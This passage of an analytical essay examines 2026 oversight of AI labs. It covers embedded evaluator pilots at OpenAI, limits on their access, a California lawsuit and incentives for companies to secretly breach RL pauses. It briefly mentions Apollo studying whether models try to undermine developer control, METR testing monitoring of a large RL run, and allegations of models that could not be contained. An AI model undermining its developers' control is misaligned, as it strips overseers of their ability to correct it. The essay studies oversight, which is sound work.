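- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run and will also test its monitoring.
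- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and intermediate versions of models among the things OpenAI may show the four firms within these limits. But none of their four tasks is to account for all of OpenAI's compute, so METR could study the largest RL run closely and never learn of a forbidden run elsewhere.

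In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the terms of the assessments. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without having been approved by OpenAI, Apollo has to involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

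Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The terms also limit how assessors can use tips. Apollo may publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

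Employees were most likely to have noticed a breach, and July's letter suggests that some would have objected to one. But objecting may have become riskier after OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who believe Balesni's account have less reason to approach an evaluator.

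The most serious public accusation came on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The state also alleges that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it could not contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Continuing risky work is different from secretly breaking a pause, and no court has yet tested these claims.

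The case may reveal more about what continued. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would keep working with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If an investigator with legal powers has received so little, ordinary observers have little reason to be reassured when they find no breach.

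### Why a lone pause gives less reason to hide

A company that pauses alone has much less to gain from cheating than one that joins an agreement. In Gan's example, secrecy is useful only because it keeps the rival paused. If the rival never stopped, continuing is worth 1.0 whether or not the company hides it, and hiding it takes extra resources. OpenAI and Anthropic both had RL on hold in the summer of 2026, but neither made its halt depend on the other's, so neither could expect a secret breach to help it win a race against a paused rival.

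A company that pauses alone for a few weeks loses far less than one that halts long enough to give a rival strategic control, and the short pause can protect it from its own accidents. Under the same payoffs, a lone pause is worth only 0.6, too little to justify stopping at all, but that figure is for the long halt.

Suppose a halt would lose the fictional developer Larkfield 2 through delay, but Larkfield expects it to save 3 by preventing another break-in. Announcing the halt gains Larkfield 1 in goodwill from customers and regulators, as long as they believe the announcement. Larkfield does best to stop, because a real halt is worth 2, a pretended one is worth 1, and carrying on openly is worth nothing.

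If the company's managers think the halt would save only 0.5, a real halt is worth −0.5. Pretending to halt is still worth 1, so they would prefer to pretend unless they expected to lose more than 1 from being found out. A lone pause can therefore give a company a reason to deceive the public and its regulators, even when it gives no reason to deceive rivals. As with an agreed pause, managers who doubt the danger are the most tempted. Nothing published shows that managers at either company reasoned like this.

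A company pausing alone can also resume openly with little consequence. It can narrow the halt or declare its own condition met, and its rivals have no reason to react because they never stopped. Under an agreement, leaving openly restarts the race, so a party that wants to continue has a stronger reason to do so in secret. The incentives of individual teams differ less between the two kinds of pause. A team leader who fears losing staff has a reason to relabel forbidden work in either, though a halt of a few weeks threatens her less than one of several years.

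The forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, about longer, compulsory pauses. Antra argues that AI is unusually tempting to develop in secret because it is useful even if nobody knows its owner has it, whereas weapons of mass destruction help mainly when others know about them. The Soviet biological weapons fit this contrast, since they were secret and so could deter nobody. Antra also guesses that restrictions on training would last no more than three or four years before someone defected, but offers no calculation. The conversation left the writer warier of a pause, though still hopeful that governments could design better incentives in advance.

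The pauses of 2026 cannot settle that disagreement, because they lasted days or weeks and the companies could end them whenever they chose. In an agreed pause, participants would have more to gain from cheating and more time to try it.
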